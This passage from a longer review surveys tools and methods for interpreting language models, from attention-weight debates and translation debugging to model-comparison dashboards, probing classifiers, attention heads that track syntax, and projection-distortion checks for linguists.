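Here $L$ is the last layer and $c_m(w)$ counts the heads that connect word $w$ at layer $m$ to tokens already on the path. Each layer back from $L$ halves the value of a connection. If a word has 3 connections at layer 12, 4 at layer 11 and 4 at layer 10, its influence from layer 10 onwards is (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2, and the tool draws two circles. If the fine-tuned model gives the same word four circles, the first two are orange and the last two are purple.

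In one task, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. For "What percentage of this farmland grows wheat?", DeRose and colleagues selected the words "more than 50%" in the answer. In the fine-tuned model, these words drew on "what" one layer earlier and on the rest of the question a layer before that. For another question, beginning "what year", fine-tuning had created or strengthened most of the connections to the answer. In a paraphrase task, the fine-tuned model focused on the phrases that made two sentences differ, while the pre-trained model gave more weight to phrases they shared.

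DeRose and colleagues infer from the question examples that the model had not merely picked up irrelevant details of the dataset. This would reassure a practitioner, since a model can score well by exploiting an accidental pattern in its training data and then fail on real inputs. But the evidence is a few selected sentences. The tool shows one input at a time, and they name the choice of inputs as a limitation. A path through the rings shows only that the weights along it exceeded a threshold, and nobody removed a connection to test whether the classification would change.

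Three NLP researchers and seven crowdworkers with some undergraduate education in computer science tried the tool. One researcher liked how quickly the colours revealed patterns, and another found the central view rather complex. All seven crowdworkers concluded that the fine-tuned model paid more attention to details relevant to the task. They may well have been right, but they could tell from the colours which model was which, and most people would expect the fine-tuned one to do better.

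### Does an attention weight explain a prediction?

Both tools depend on attention weights, and a dispute over whether such weights explain a model's predictions began before either tool appeared. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read text in both directions. Just before making a prediction, these models use a single attention step to mix the hidden states of all the words. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights in this step explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

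Kendall's $\tau$ measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention weights and gradients had an average $\tau$ of 0.37. Attention weights and the effect of removing each word on the output had an average of about 0.30. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, agreement with gradients was close to zero, at 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes. A much simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention step reached about 0.65 on both datasets.

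To test whether the attention weights matter, Jain and Wallace shuffled them among the words 100 times for each text, keeping the rest of the model fixed. In many cases the output barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on one word. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the original that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For a negative film review, the model originally gave most weight to "waste". The alternative put the weight on other words, notably "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01, which means strongly negative. A heatmap of either set would look like an explanation, but the two would contradict each other.

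Changing the attention weights can have little effect on a prediction partly because attention computes a weighted average of hidden states, $\sum_i a_i h_i$. In a recurrent network, every hidden state can contain information about the whole text. If all the $h_i$ were nearly equal to some vector $h$, the average would be close to $h$ for any weights that sum to 1. An exception was the detection of diabetes in hospital notes. When the patient had diabetes, a few words were decisive, and changing the weights did change the prediction.

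Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with everything else. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. They proposed four tests, again on BiLSTMs:

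- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to weight all words equally. On two news datasets this hardly reduced performance, so attention was unnecessary there and those datasets could not settle the question.
- **Random variation.** They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On some data, the weights varied considerably even without an adversary.
- **Reuse in a simpler model.** They gave the weights to a model that sees each word without its context, and measured whether it performed better.
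- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole model to match the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible.

The third test gives the best evidence for attention. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1:

| Source of the weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
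| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| The original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| The trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

Weights from the original model helped most, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights helped much less, except on a dataset about anaemia, where they did as well as the original ones. But the adversaries' predictions closely matched the original model's. On IMDb, one adversary scored 0.906 against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. These alternatives were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

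The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model computes. They conclude that attention can provide plausible explanations, but that anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation should be cautious. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth either, and that several explanations may be valid at once.

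It is less clear how much of this applies to transformers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerns classifiers with a single attention mechanism. BERT's smaller version has 144 heads, and the residual stream carries each token's hidden state past all of them, which makes it harder to read an explanation from one head. A practitioner can reasonably use an attention map to form a guess about a fault, but should then test the guess by changing the input or switching off the head. If she only wants to know which words influenced an output, she can find out more directly by removing them one at a time.

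Better methods do not solve the problem if users misread the results. In a 2020 study titled *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. Participants looked for typical modelling problems using SHAP and InterpretML's generalised additive models, two common tools that show how much each input variable contributes to a prediction. Many trusted the displays too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what they showed. The study used tabular data, where variables have names such as age or occupation. There is little reason to expect fewer mistakes with attention heads, which have no such names.

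### Tracking down a translation error

A display is more useful for debugging when it helps to rule out a cause. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from machine translation. A German-to-English model translated "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird" as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", omitting "dunkel" (dark). It should have produced "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets".

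The model was almost certainly a recurrent network and not a transformer, although Strobelt and colleagues do not name its design. It worked in five stages, and the user in their example checks each of them:

1. **Encoder.** This part turns each German word into a vector. The tool searches 50,000 training sentences for the 20 most similar vectors and shows the sentences they came from. For "dunkel", most of them used the same word or a variation of it, so the encoder seemed to work.
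2. **Decoder.** This part keeps a vector for the English text so far. The vectors at "gets" and "streets" resembled those from training sentences that continued with "dark", "darker" or "darkness", so the decoder was also an unlikely cause.
3. **Attention.** A thick line connected the position after "gets" to "dunkel". The model was drawing on the right German word.
4. **Prediction.** The list of likely next words had "to" slightly ahead of "dark". The model was almost undecided, and the last stage should be able to correct a near tie.
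5. **Search.** The tool draws all the partial translations that the software considered. None of them contained "dark".

The search stage uses beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps only the $K$ most probable after each word. Suppose $K$ is 2 and the two partial translations have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The first could continue with "to" (0.40) or "dark" (0.38), and the second has one likely continuation (0.90). Multiplying each translation's probability by that of its next word gives 0.20, 0.19 and 0.36. Beam search keeps the translations with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.20. It discards the one ending in "dark", which it would have kept with $K = 3$, even if the rest of that sentence would have been excellent.

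To test this diagnosis, the user clicks on "dark" in the list of likely words, which forces the search to include it. The model then completes the sentence correctly. This is more convincing than a series of pictures because the click changes the computation and produces the predicted result. It does not prove that the search alone was at fault, because a narrow search would have done no harm if the prediction stage had ranked "dark" first. Strobelt and colleagues call a search error the most likely cause and think a larger $K$ would probably have helped, but they did not report testing this on the whole dataset.

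An early version of Seq2Seq-Vis drew each hidden state as a line chart, as LSTMVis does, but domain scientists rejected the charts as too noisy. The final version shows words and their probabilities instead.

This process of elimination is harder to repeat with a current chat model, because attention and the other calculations alternate through dozens of layers, leaving no separate stages to rule out one by one. The choice of words is still a separate step outside the network, so practitioners can check whether a bad output came from the model's probabilities or from the settings used to pick a word from them. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) lists later tools that draw the search tree and let users change it, including one that guides text generation with user-set constraints.

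### Changing the input to see what happens

All the checks so far start from the model's internals, but many faults are visible from outside. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020), or LIT, starts with questions about behaviour, such as what kind of examples the model performs poorly on, why it made a given prediction, and whether it stays consistent if the user changes the style, the verb tense or the gender of a pronoun. LIT shows attention maps, scatterplots, coloured text and accuracy tables in one browser window, and a selection in one updates the others. Users can also edit an example and run the model again, or compare two models or two inputs side by side.

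In one example, Tenney and colleagues test whether a BERT model that classifies film reviews can handle negation. They searched a standard test set for the word "not" and found 56 reviews, all of which the model classified correctly, but these might just have been easy. So they edited one of them, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie". Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive, as it should. The coloured text had already suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important, but the edits tested this directly.

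Another example is a model that decides which person a pronoun refers to. Tenney and colleagues selected sentences about occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the person with that occupation, the model was right for 83% of male pronouns and 37.5% of female ones. Finding this serious fault took only labelled sentences, a filter and a table. Someone who wants to repair the model then knows which sentences to add to its training data, or at least which to test again afterwards.

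LIT can also help users search the training data for the causes of an error. A T5 model had written that the cricketer Alastair Cook was replaced as captain "by former captain". Tenney and colleagues retrieved the 25 training examples whose internal vectors were closest to the one at the point of the error. "Captain" appeared in them 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" 3 times. They concluded that the data had strongly biased the model towards the wrong phrase. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence would be stronger if they had also retrained the model without those examples.

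The 2020 version of LIT could handle about 10,000 examples at once and could not monitor a model during training, which T3-Vis could do to some extent. The project has since expanded. According to its page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, it now also covers images and tables and includes examples for debugging the prompts of generative models. (PAIR is a research group at Google.)

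### Comparing the answers of two models

Accuracy tables work when each input has one right answer. When a model writes emails or explains code, many answers are acceptable, so it is harder to tell whether the last change helped. Developers often use another language model to compare the old and new models' answers, pick the better one and explain the choice.

For *LLM Comparator*, Kahng, Tenney and colleagues (2024) talked to more than 20 engineers and researchers at Google who used automatic judges to compare models. They usually loaded the results into a spreadsheet, which is poorly suited to long texts, and wrote separate scripts to calculate averages. Beyond a single score, they wanted to know when the new model was better, why the judge preferred it and how the answers differed.

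The judge rates each pair of answers from 1.5 ("A is much better") to −1.5 ("B is much better"). Since judges can favour an answer because of its position, the software collects several ratings and swaps the order for half of them. Model A wins if the average rating is above 0.25, B wins if it is below −0.25, and anything in between is a tie. For example, if the six ratings for a prompt are 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the average is 0.5, so A wins.

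LLM Comparator displays the prompts and both answers in a large table. Charts beside it show the results for each category of prompt, the judge's most common reasons, and phrases that one model uses much more than the other. It also draws 95% confidence intervals. If model A wins 54% of 400 prompts without any ties, the interval runs from roughly 49% to 59%, so the models may be equally good. For a category with only 40 prompts, the interval at the same win rate would run from about 39% to 69%.

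Kahng and colleagues describe a typical use, with details changed for confidentiality. A research engineer has trained a model on more recent data, and it wins 54% of comparisons. The tool shows that it does especially well on news, where the judge often praises its up-to-date information and the older model frequently writes "I'm sorry but". This suggests that the new data had the intended effect. But the new model almost never apologises, so the engineer suspects that it sometimes invents an answer and asks a colleague to investigate. She could not have seen the likely benefit or the possible problem from the win rate alone.

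In an observational study, six Google employees used the tool on their own recent evaluations. One read many examples in full because the judge is not always right. Another hid the scores and tried to predict them. Three searched for phrases they already knew were bad signs, such as "unfortunately", which often comes before a refusal. A later survey of 26 repeat users found similar habits. Eighteen often or always read individual prompts and answers, 15 often formed hypotheses about the model's behaviour, and 12 often looked for known bad patterns. Twenty-two were satisfied with how the tool displayed answers, but only 12 were satisfied with its search for patterns.

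More than 1,000 people at Google used LLM Comparator in its first five months, and over 280 of them analysed at least three evaluations. Few papers in this field report similar use. The figures do not measure whether the models got better, and a direct link from Google's evaluation software helped bring users to the tool. Still, people returned to it during their ordinary work, which is stronger evidence of usefulness than approval after a demonstration.

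Other tools use the same approach for different choices. On its *LLM Comparator* page, Google recommends comparing two prompts or two tunings of the same model side by side, as well as two different models. *EvalLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lets users write their own criteria for judging a prompt's outputs. Users can also rate a few outputs by hand, and the system calculates how often the automatic judge agrees with them. This check is sensible because the judge's mistakes affect the results of all these tools. *CLEAR*, an open-source package, has a model comment on each output, turns the comments into a list of recurring problems and counts how often each occurs.

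### Reading what an agent did

The newest problem is the length of the records that agents produce. An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The record of one run, called a transcript, can be longer than a book, and an evaluation may contain thousands of runs. A score shows that a run failed, but the cause could be the model, the prompt, a broken tool or an impossible task. As in the translation example, the practitioner has to find which part is at fault, but now most of the parts are outside the network.

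Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, has a viewer that shows a run message by message, including every tool call. Docent, which the non-profit research lab Transluce released in 2025, is for collections of transcripts too large to read. It uses a language model to summarise the transcripts, search them for behaviour the user describes in plain words, and group similar findings. Users should treat these summaries as cautiously as an automatic judge's ratings, so each summary should always link directly to the original passage.

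Looking at behaviour has probably displaced looking at internals for most everyday work on language models. Comparing answers or reading transcripts also works with closed commercial models. Research on such comparisons continues, and *Token Signatures of Code* (2026), which compares how language models write code, cites LLM Comparator. However, the best usage figures come from a single company and do not show what its engineers stopped using. Practitioners' tools still include internal methods, such as LIT's method for colouring the parts of a prompt according to their influence on the output.

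In the examples above, practitioners could correct labels, add training sentences, widen a search or change a dataset without knowing which attention head was responsible for the problem. Internals matter more to practitioners who can change them, for instance by removing heads, or who suspect that a model gives the right answers for the wrong reasons and have no test inputs that would reveal it.

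## What do linguists need to see?

Linguists want to know which distinctions of form and meaning a language model represents, which layer they appear in, and which words do not fit the pattern. They are usually not trying to repair the model.

Suppose she wants to find out whether a model keeps track of grammatical number, so that it can choose between "is" and "are". A single sentence will not tell her. She needs a set like this one:

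| Beginning of the sentence | Subject | Nearest noun | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | Singular | Singular | is |
| The key to the cabinets | Singular | Plural | is |
| The keys to the cabinet | Plural | Singular | are |
| The keys to the cabinets | Plural | Plural | are |

In the top and bottom rows, the subject and the nearest noun have the same number, so a model that copied the nearest noun's number would do as well as one that found the subject. Only the two middle rows can distinguish these explanations. The linguist also needs the same design with many other nouns, in case the result depends on "key". Every word needs a label too, because a tool can't group subjects that aren't labelled as subjects.

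Linguists also need to compare layers, because information about a word can move to other words from one layer to the next. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews a study by Hao and Linzen of how BERT chooses verb forms. In early layers, information about whether the subject was singular or plural was concentrated at the subject. In the middle layers it was spread over several words, and in later layers it was concentrated at the verb. A plot of one word at one layer would not have shown most of this change.

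Such questions were easier to answer with older language software, which often ran as a chain of programs, for instance one for parts of speech and another for sentence structure. Brath and colleagues point out that people could learn something from the output of each stage. A single network trained end to end has no such stages, so linguists have to recover the distinctions from hidden states or attention weights.

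### Measuring how context changes a word

In *LMFingerprints*, Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues (2022) present a tool for studying contextualisation, the effect of the surrounding sentence on a word's hidden state. They interviewed two postdoctoral researchers in computational linguistics, who typically spent a long time looking through numbers before they had a hypothesis to test. The tool therefore had to describe contextualisation, work for different models, and show word groups and layers separately.

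Some of its scores measure the degree of contextualisation. Self-similarity, a score introduced by Ethayarajh in 2019, is the average cosine similarity between a word's hidden states in different sentences at the same layer:

$$\text{self-similarity}(w) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the hidden states for word $w$ in $n$ sentences. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose a word has the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) in three sentences. All three have length 1, so the cosine of each pair is just the sum of the products of their entries:

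| Pair | Calculation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.6 |

The average is 1.4 / 3, or about 0.47. If the sentence had no effect on the word, all three vectors would be the same and the score would be 1, so a lower score means more contextualisation.

A low score does not tell the linguist what the context added. For that, the tool finds the hidden states nearest to a word's own, leaves out other occurrences of the same word, and checks what the remaining neighbours have in common with it:

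| Score | What the word and its neighbours may share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | Related meanings in WordNet, a database of word meanings | girl, woman |
| Same part of speech | The same word class | drive, walk |
| Same next part of speech | The class of the word that follows | *day* is, *weather* will |
| Lexical similarity | Spelling | drive, driver |
| Positional similarity | Position in the sentence | Both fourth |
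| Same context | The sentence itself | Two words from one sentence |

The tool averages each score for every distinct word and for the whole corpus. The corpus averages allow a quick comparison of models, but they can hide the pattern that a linguist is looking for. If two equally frequent words have self-similarities of 0.3 and 0.9, the mean of 0.6 describes neither. The overview also ranks the layers for each score and draws the ranks as circles, with the largest circles for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked layers. Sevastjanova and colleagues note that this view doesn't show how dominant a pattern is. A score that rises from 0.50 to 0.52 across twelve layers would look the same as one that rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A click opens a line chart with the actual values.

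A circular chart shows the word averages, with the words grouped by part of speech around the edge and one coloured line per layer. The designers had already tried parallel coordinates, which became too cluttered, and a matrix, which took up too much space. The two linguists needed some time to get used to the circular chart, but they liked being able to compare several kinds of phenomena at once.

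Sevastjanova and colleagues applied the scores to 800 sentences from the news domain and six models with 12 layers each. In BERT's early layers, a word's neighbours tended to resemble it in spelling and meaning. In the middle layers, they tended to be the same type of name, such as place names, or to stand next to words of the same class. In the upper layers, they more often came from the same sentence. In the phrase "New York city", BERT placed "York" near "New" and "city", but GPT-2 placed it near "Jersey", "Angeles" and "Francisco". One likely reason is that GPT-2 has no access to "city" when it processes "York".

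The hidden states of numbers changed little with context. Years in particular kept other numbers as neighbours even in the upper layers. Function words such as "the" and "a" changed a lot, and in BERT's upper layers their neighbours were often nouns and verbs from the same sentence. Researchers tend to distrust an explanation that assigns high importance to function words. Sevastjanova and colleagues suggest that these words may matter more than people assume, because their hidden states also carry some of the sentence's meaning, but say that this needs further experiments. However, all the words in a sentence become more alike in BERT's upper layers, and this alone may explain why "the" moves towards the nouns.

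Scores from different models are hard to compare. In GPT-2's last layer, almost any two hidden states have a cosine similarity near 1, so a self-similarity of 0.98 there would not show that context has no effect. To interpret that score, a linguist would first need to know the average cosine similarity between pairs of unrelated words.

To validate the scores, Sevastjanova and colleagues compared them with earlier findings on BERT, which do not always agree. For example, one study located information about parts of speech in the first two layers, and another located it in layers 6 to 8. The new score peaked in layers 3 and 4, which Sevastjanova and colleagues count as similar to the first result. This is weak support, because a new measure will often come close to one of two conflicting results. The agreement on more complex syntax is more convincing, since earlier studies and the new score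 all pointed to layers 6 to 9.

### Probing classifiers and clusters

Most of those earlier findings came from probing classifiers, which are small models trained to predict a linguistic property from the hidden states of a larger one. For example, the linguist labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, records their hidden states at one layer, trains the classifier to predict the labels, and tests it on new examples. High accuracy suggests that the layer contains the information. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information is easiest to extract.

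The classifier may also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the hidden states. To check this, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels, which a probe can only predict by memorising them. Millière explains their measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. In an invented example, a complex probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a simple probe scores 94% and 60%. The simple probe is slightly less accurate, but it gives better evidence about the model because its selectivity is 34 points, compared with 5 for the complex probe.

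A probe can also only test for categories that somebody has already labelled. Berger (2020), in *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings*, therefore replaced the labels with clusters. The method takes BERT's hidden states for every word in a corpus, 75,000 to 250,000 vectors in the corpora tested, and sorts them into 50 groups of similar vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. One cluster might turn out to contain verbs and another the names of places, but nobody decides this in advance. The user has to work out what each cluster means from three linked displays:

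- **Word membership** shows how a word's occurrences are divided among the clusters. If "master" occurs 40 times, 30 times in a cluster of nouns and 10 times in a cluster of adjectives, its shares are 0.75 and 0.25. A share of 1 suggests that context hardly matters for that word.
- **Span length** shows how many neighbouring words in a sentence fall into the same cluster. Long spans may be phrases, such as dates.
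- **Co-occurrence** shows which clusters appear in the same sentence, and how far apart. A peak at a distance of one word might come from adjectives followed by nouns.

Berger's example uses a book about Scottish cathedrals and abbeys. The user selects words that belong to more than one cluster and finds adjective-noun pairs in which the adjective could also be a noun. Three computer science students who explored the tool freely found adjectives and nouns, dates, and groups of words about religion and parts of buildings. One noticed that words were spread over more clusters in later layers. Another found the display so complex that it was sometimes a hindrance.

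The method removes one assumption but adds others. K-means always returns the number of clusters it is set to return, so getting 50 does not show that BERT makes 50 distinctions. The students found mostly familiar categories, although the method was meant to find things that no one had thought to label. This may be due more to the students than to the method. Berger planned to later consult linguists, who would be better able to recognise an unusual category.

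### Attention heads that track grammar

In a dependency analysis, every word except the main one depends on another word, called its head. This section calls it the governing word to avoid confusion with attention heads. In "the cat chased the mouse", "mouse" depends on the verb "chased" and each "the" depends on its noun. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested whether BERT's attention heads follow these dependencies. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the attention head's prediction, and compared the predictions with human annotations of *Wall Street Journal* articles. They also tested a simple rule for each type of dependency, such as "always choose the next word".

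| Relation | Best attention head (layer-head) | Accuracy | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and particle ("picked up") | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Determiner and noun ("the cat") | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and direct object ("chased the mouse") | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object ("in the house") | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying another noun ("tax law") | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
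| Verb and subject ("cats sleep") | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Linguists need to see an attention head's accuracy alongside that of a simple rule. For nouns that modify nouns, the accuracy of 70.4% is only slightly better than the 70.2% achieved by choosing the next word. The results for determiners and direct objects are much stronger. But no attention head is good at syntax overall, and Clark and colleagues do not claim that individual heads capture dependency structure as a whole.

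A probing classifier measured the syntactic information in all 144 heads combined. Given their attention weights and a fixed vector for each word, it found the correct governing word 77% of the time, while a classifier given only word vectors and the distances between words reached 58%. The same probe reached 30% on attention from a version of BERT with random weights everywhere except the input vectors, so most of the performance depends on what BERT learned in training.

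Clark and colleagues also found a head that links expressions for the same person or thing, such as "she" and "the minister". It linked an expression to a correct earlier one 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a method that matches the main word of each expression and 69% for a more elaborate rule-based system.

Whether attention explains a prediction matters less to linguists. In reply to Jain and Wallace, Clark and colleagues say that their goal is to find out what a model has learned. They consider a head that tracks a syntactic relation an important finding even if the model does not always use it for a given task. That answer would not be enough for a practitioner looking for the cause of an error.

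*Dodrio* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) presents a browser tool that visualises this kind of analysis, drawing each attention head as a circle. Blue circles are heads that follow syntax, red circles are heads that follow meaning, and a darker colour means a closer match. Larger circles are more important heads, by default those whose largest weights are high on average. Clicking on a circle shows the head's attention for one sentence, and a comparison view draws the links predicted by several heads below those from a human annotation or an automatic parser. This is close to what a linguist would want, because she can see which word a head gets wrong.

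The colours are less reliable. Wang and colleagues define a head's syntactic score as its highest accuracy on any single relation. On Clark and colleagues' data, head 8-11 would score about 0.94 for its accuracy on determiners, although no head gets more than 34.5% of all links right. The score also does not subtract the accuracy of a simple positional rule. A head that always looked at the previous word would score about 0.91 because of its accuracy on verb particles, and Dodrio would colour it dark blue even if it had learned no grammar. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that give more than half their attention to the previous word. A linguist should therefore use the overview to choose heads to inspect, and then compare them with a rule based on position.

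### Does the model use the information?

Like the logit lens, these methods do not show whether the model uses the information they find. Millière describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed information about properties such as part of speech from a model's hidden states and measured the effect on its predictions. Removing a property that a probe could read easily did not always change the predictions much.

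Researchers have shown that some of the grammatical properties a model encodes affect its output. Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number from BERT's hidden states, and BERT became worse at choosing verb forms. Ravfogel and colleagues changed BERT's encoding of whether a word was inside a relative clause, and its choice of verb forms changed in line with English grammar. In an earlier study of a recurrent network, Giulianelli and colleagues took sentences for which the network had chosen the wrong verb form and improved its accuracy by moving its internal state slightly towards the correct number.

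Millière uses these results to apply a philosophical account of representation. For a pattern in a model to represent a feature such as "plural", the pattern must carry information about that feature, the model must use this information, and the pattern must sometimes be wrong. Probes test only the first condition. Erasing the information tests the second, and correcting a wrong state, as Giulianelli and colleagues did, tests the third.

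*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) tests whether a language model uses a shared mechanism for several related constructions. In "I know what the cat chased", "what" is the object of "chased" but comes before it. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. Sentences such as "It was the mouse that the cat chased" have a similar gap, and many theories treat the two types as related. The method, a selective form of activation patching, takes the part of a hidden state that signals a gap in one construction and inserts it into a sentence of another type that has no gap. If the model then continues the sentence as though it had a gap, the two constructions share at least part of a mechanism. The study found that the effect carried over between many types of construction.

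*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) presents this result as evidence of a shared representation across seven types of construction in Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model. Transfer was uneven, with common constructions such as questions acting mainly as sources and rare ones such as topicalisation ("The mouse, the cat chased") as recipients. The effects were also stronger when both sentences were about living things or both about lifeless things. This suggests that the shared mechanism isn't purely syntactic, which would interest a linguist at least as much as the main result.

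Researchers have also used sparse autoencoder features to study such questions. Millière describes a 2024 study by Marks and colleagues in which fewer than 100 connected components explained much of how a small model matched verbs to their subjects. Some features detected the subject's number and others detected the start of an intervening phrase. The model then moved the number information to the end of that phrase, where it was needed. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same phenomenon. It treats features and the words the language model generates as variables in one causal model, and defines what a feature means by its behaviour, so a linguist who follows this approach would not have to trust the feature's label.

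Researchers can also check features against categories known in advance. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* uses pairs of a syntactic position and a word, such as "actor" as the subject, and measures how often a feature is more active on a sentence with that pair than on one without it. Ordinary sparse autoencoders did worse on this measure than autoencoders trained to match the pairs. This was to be expected, but it means a linguist can't assume that the features will follow her categories. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in their assumptions, aims and set-ups make it hard to say how effective the method is. They assess separately whether features make sense to people, reflect the model's mechanism, and are useful for changing its behaviour.

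LMFingerprints, Berger's clusters, Dodrio and LayerFlow (a newer tool for comparing hidden states) do not include interventions of this kind. A linguist can use them to find a pattern, but she has to write code, or work with someone who can, to test whether the model relies on it.

### When the plot misplaces the words

Many of these displays are projections, which inevitably distort some distances between points. Suppose four hidden states are all equally far from one another. On a flat surface, at most three points can be equally far apart, so at least one pair has to look closer or further apart than it is. With 150 points and 768 dimensions, there are far more such conflicts, and each projection method resolves them differently. PCA finds the directions along which the points vary most, and can place distant points close together. UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together, but it makes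 distances between groups unreliable.

Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025), in *LayerFlow*, try to make these errors visible. The tool draws one scatterplot per layer, side by side, and connects each word's positions from layer to layer. Users can then add several checks:

- outlines around clusters calculated from the original vectors and around those calculated from the plot, which should coincide
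- a matrix of the original distances between all pairs of words
- lines from each word to its nearest neighbours among the original vectors, which should be short
- colours that mark words with false neighbours on the screen, or with true neighbours missing

LayerFlow also labels each cluster with its most common property and shows how certain the label is:

$$\text{certainty} = \left(\frac{\text{words with the label in the cluster}}{\text{words with the label in the plot}}\right)^2 \left(\frac{\text{words with the label in the cluster}}{\text{words in the cluster}}\right)^2$$

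Suppose a cluster of 20 words contains 18 that come before a noun, and the whole plot contains 24 such words. The certainty is (18/24)² × (18/20)², or about 0.46. The label fits 90% of the cluster, but a quarter of the words it describes are outside it.

A computational linguist tried the tool on the words "strike", "cell" and "post" in BERT. For "strike", the lines between neighbours showed that PCA had separated many words that belonged together, while a version of UMAP kept them in three distinct groups. For "cell", PCA worked well, separating phones from the other meanings and, in some layers, biological cells from prison cells. UMAP's plot of "cell" scored poorly for quality, but the linguist traced this to the clustering algorithm, which had merged several meanings that the plot kept apart. For "post", the original vectors in the early layers were so similar that there were hardly any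 clusters to preserve, yet UMAP still drew distinct groups.

In these cases the warnings needed as much interpretation as the plots, and the linguist concluded that judging a projection takes several warnings. The experts found the quality scores one of the hardest parts of the tool to understand. LayerFlow also adds its own distortion by moving some clusters up or down to keep the connecting lines from overlapping. Sevastjanova and colleagues accept this to make neighbourhoods easier to follow. A linguist can also skip the projection and use the original vectors to test whether BERT separates two meanings of "cell", by comparing the average cosine similarity within each meaning with the average between them.

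### Seeing one's own theory in the picture

Even a faithful plot can mislead someone who hopes to find a particular result. Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that language data carries a special risk because everyone who speaks a language already has a theory of how it works. When an explanation is incomplete, people fill the gaps from that theory and may believe they have understood the model. To avoid this, an explanation has to reflect the model's behaviour, be complete, and take the reader's own ideas about language into account.

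Sevastjanova and El-Assady structure their argument as a decision tree. If an explanation is accurate and fits what the reader believes, she keeps her beliefs and learns something about the model. If it is accurate but does not fit, she can change her mind or explain the conflict away. If it is inaccurate, a sceptical reader learns nothing, and a trusting one ends up with a false belief. The last case is the most dangerous, and they cite an experiment in which even random heatmaps increased people's trust in a model's predictions.

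Linguists do not all start from the same theory. A computational linguist's ideas depend partly on the methods she uses, and a theoretical linguist's on the theory she studies. Sevastjanova and El-Assady give the importance of function words as an example of where the two may disagree. Someone who routinely deletes "the" and "of" before an analysis might dismiss the LMFingerprints result on function words as noise, while someone who studies determiners might see it as confirming her view. Similarly, Clark and colleagues found that in phrases with a possessive "'s", one attention head picked out the "'s" itself, whereas the annotators had marked the noun before it. The head's choice was an error according to the official labels, but Clark and colleagues counted it as correct because it was a different but still systematic analysis.

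The paper is a thought experiment and has no data on how often linguists fall into this trap. It also starts from a contested theory of language, that language models learn form but not meaning. No tool can meet its demand for completeness, as Sevastjanova and El-Assady more or less admit. Their practical suggestions are more useful: testing what users have understood, showing contrasting cases, and letting people explore before they settle on a hypothesis. Linguists could also write down a prediction before opening the plot, and look at the same plot for a model with random weights. If the pattern they expected appears there too, it did not come from training.

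### When is a finding about a model a finding about language?

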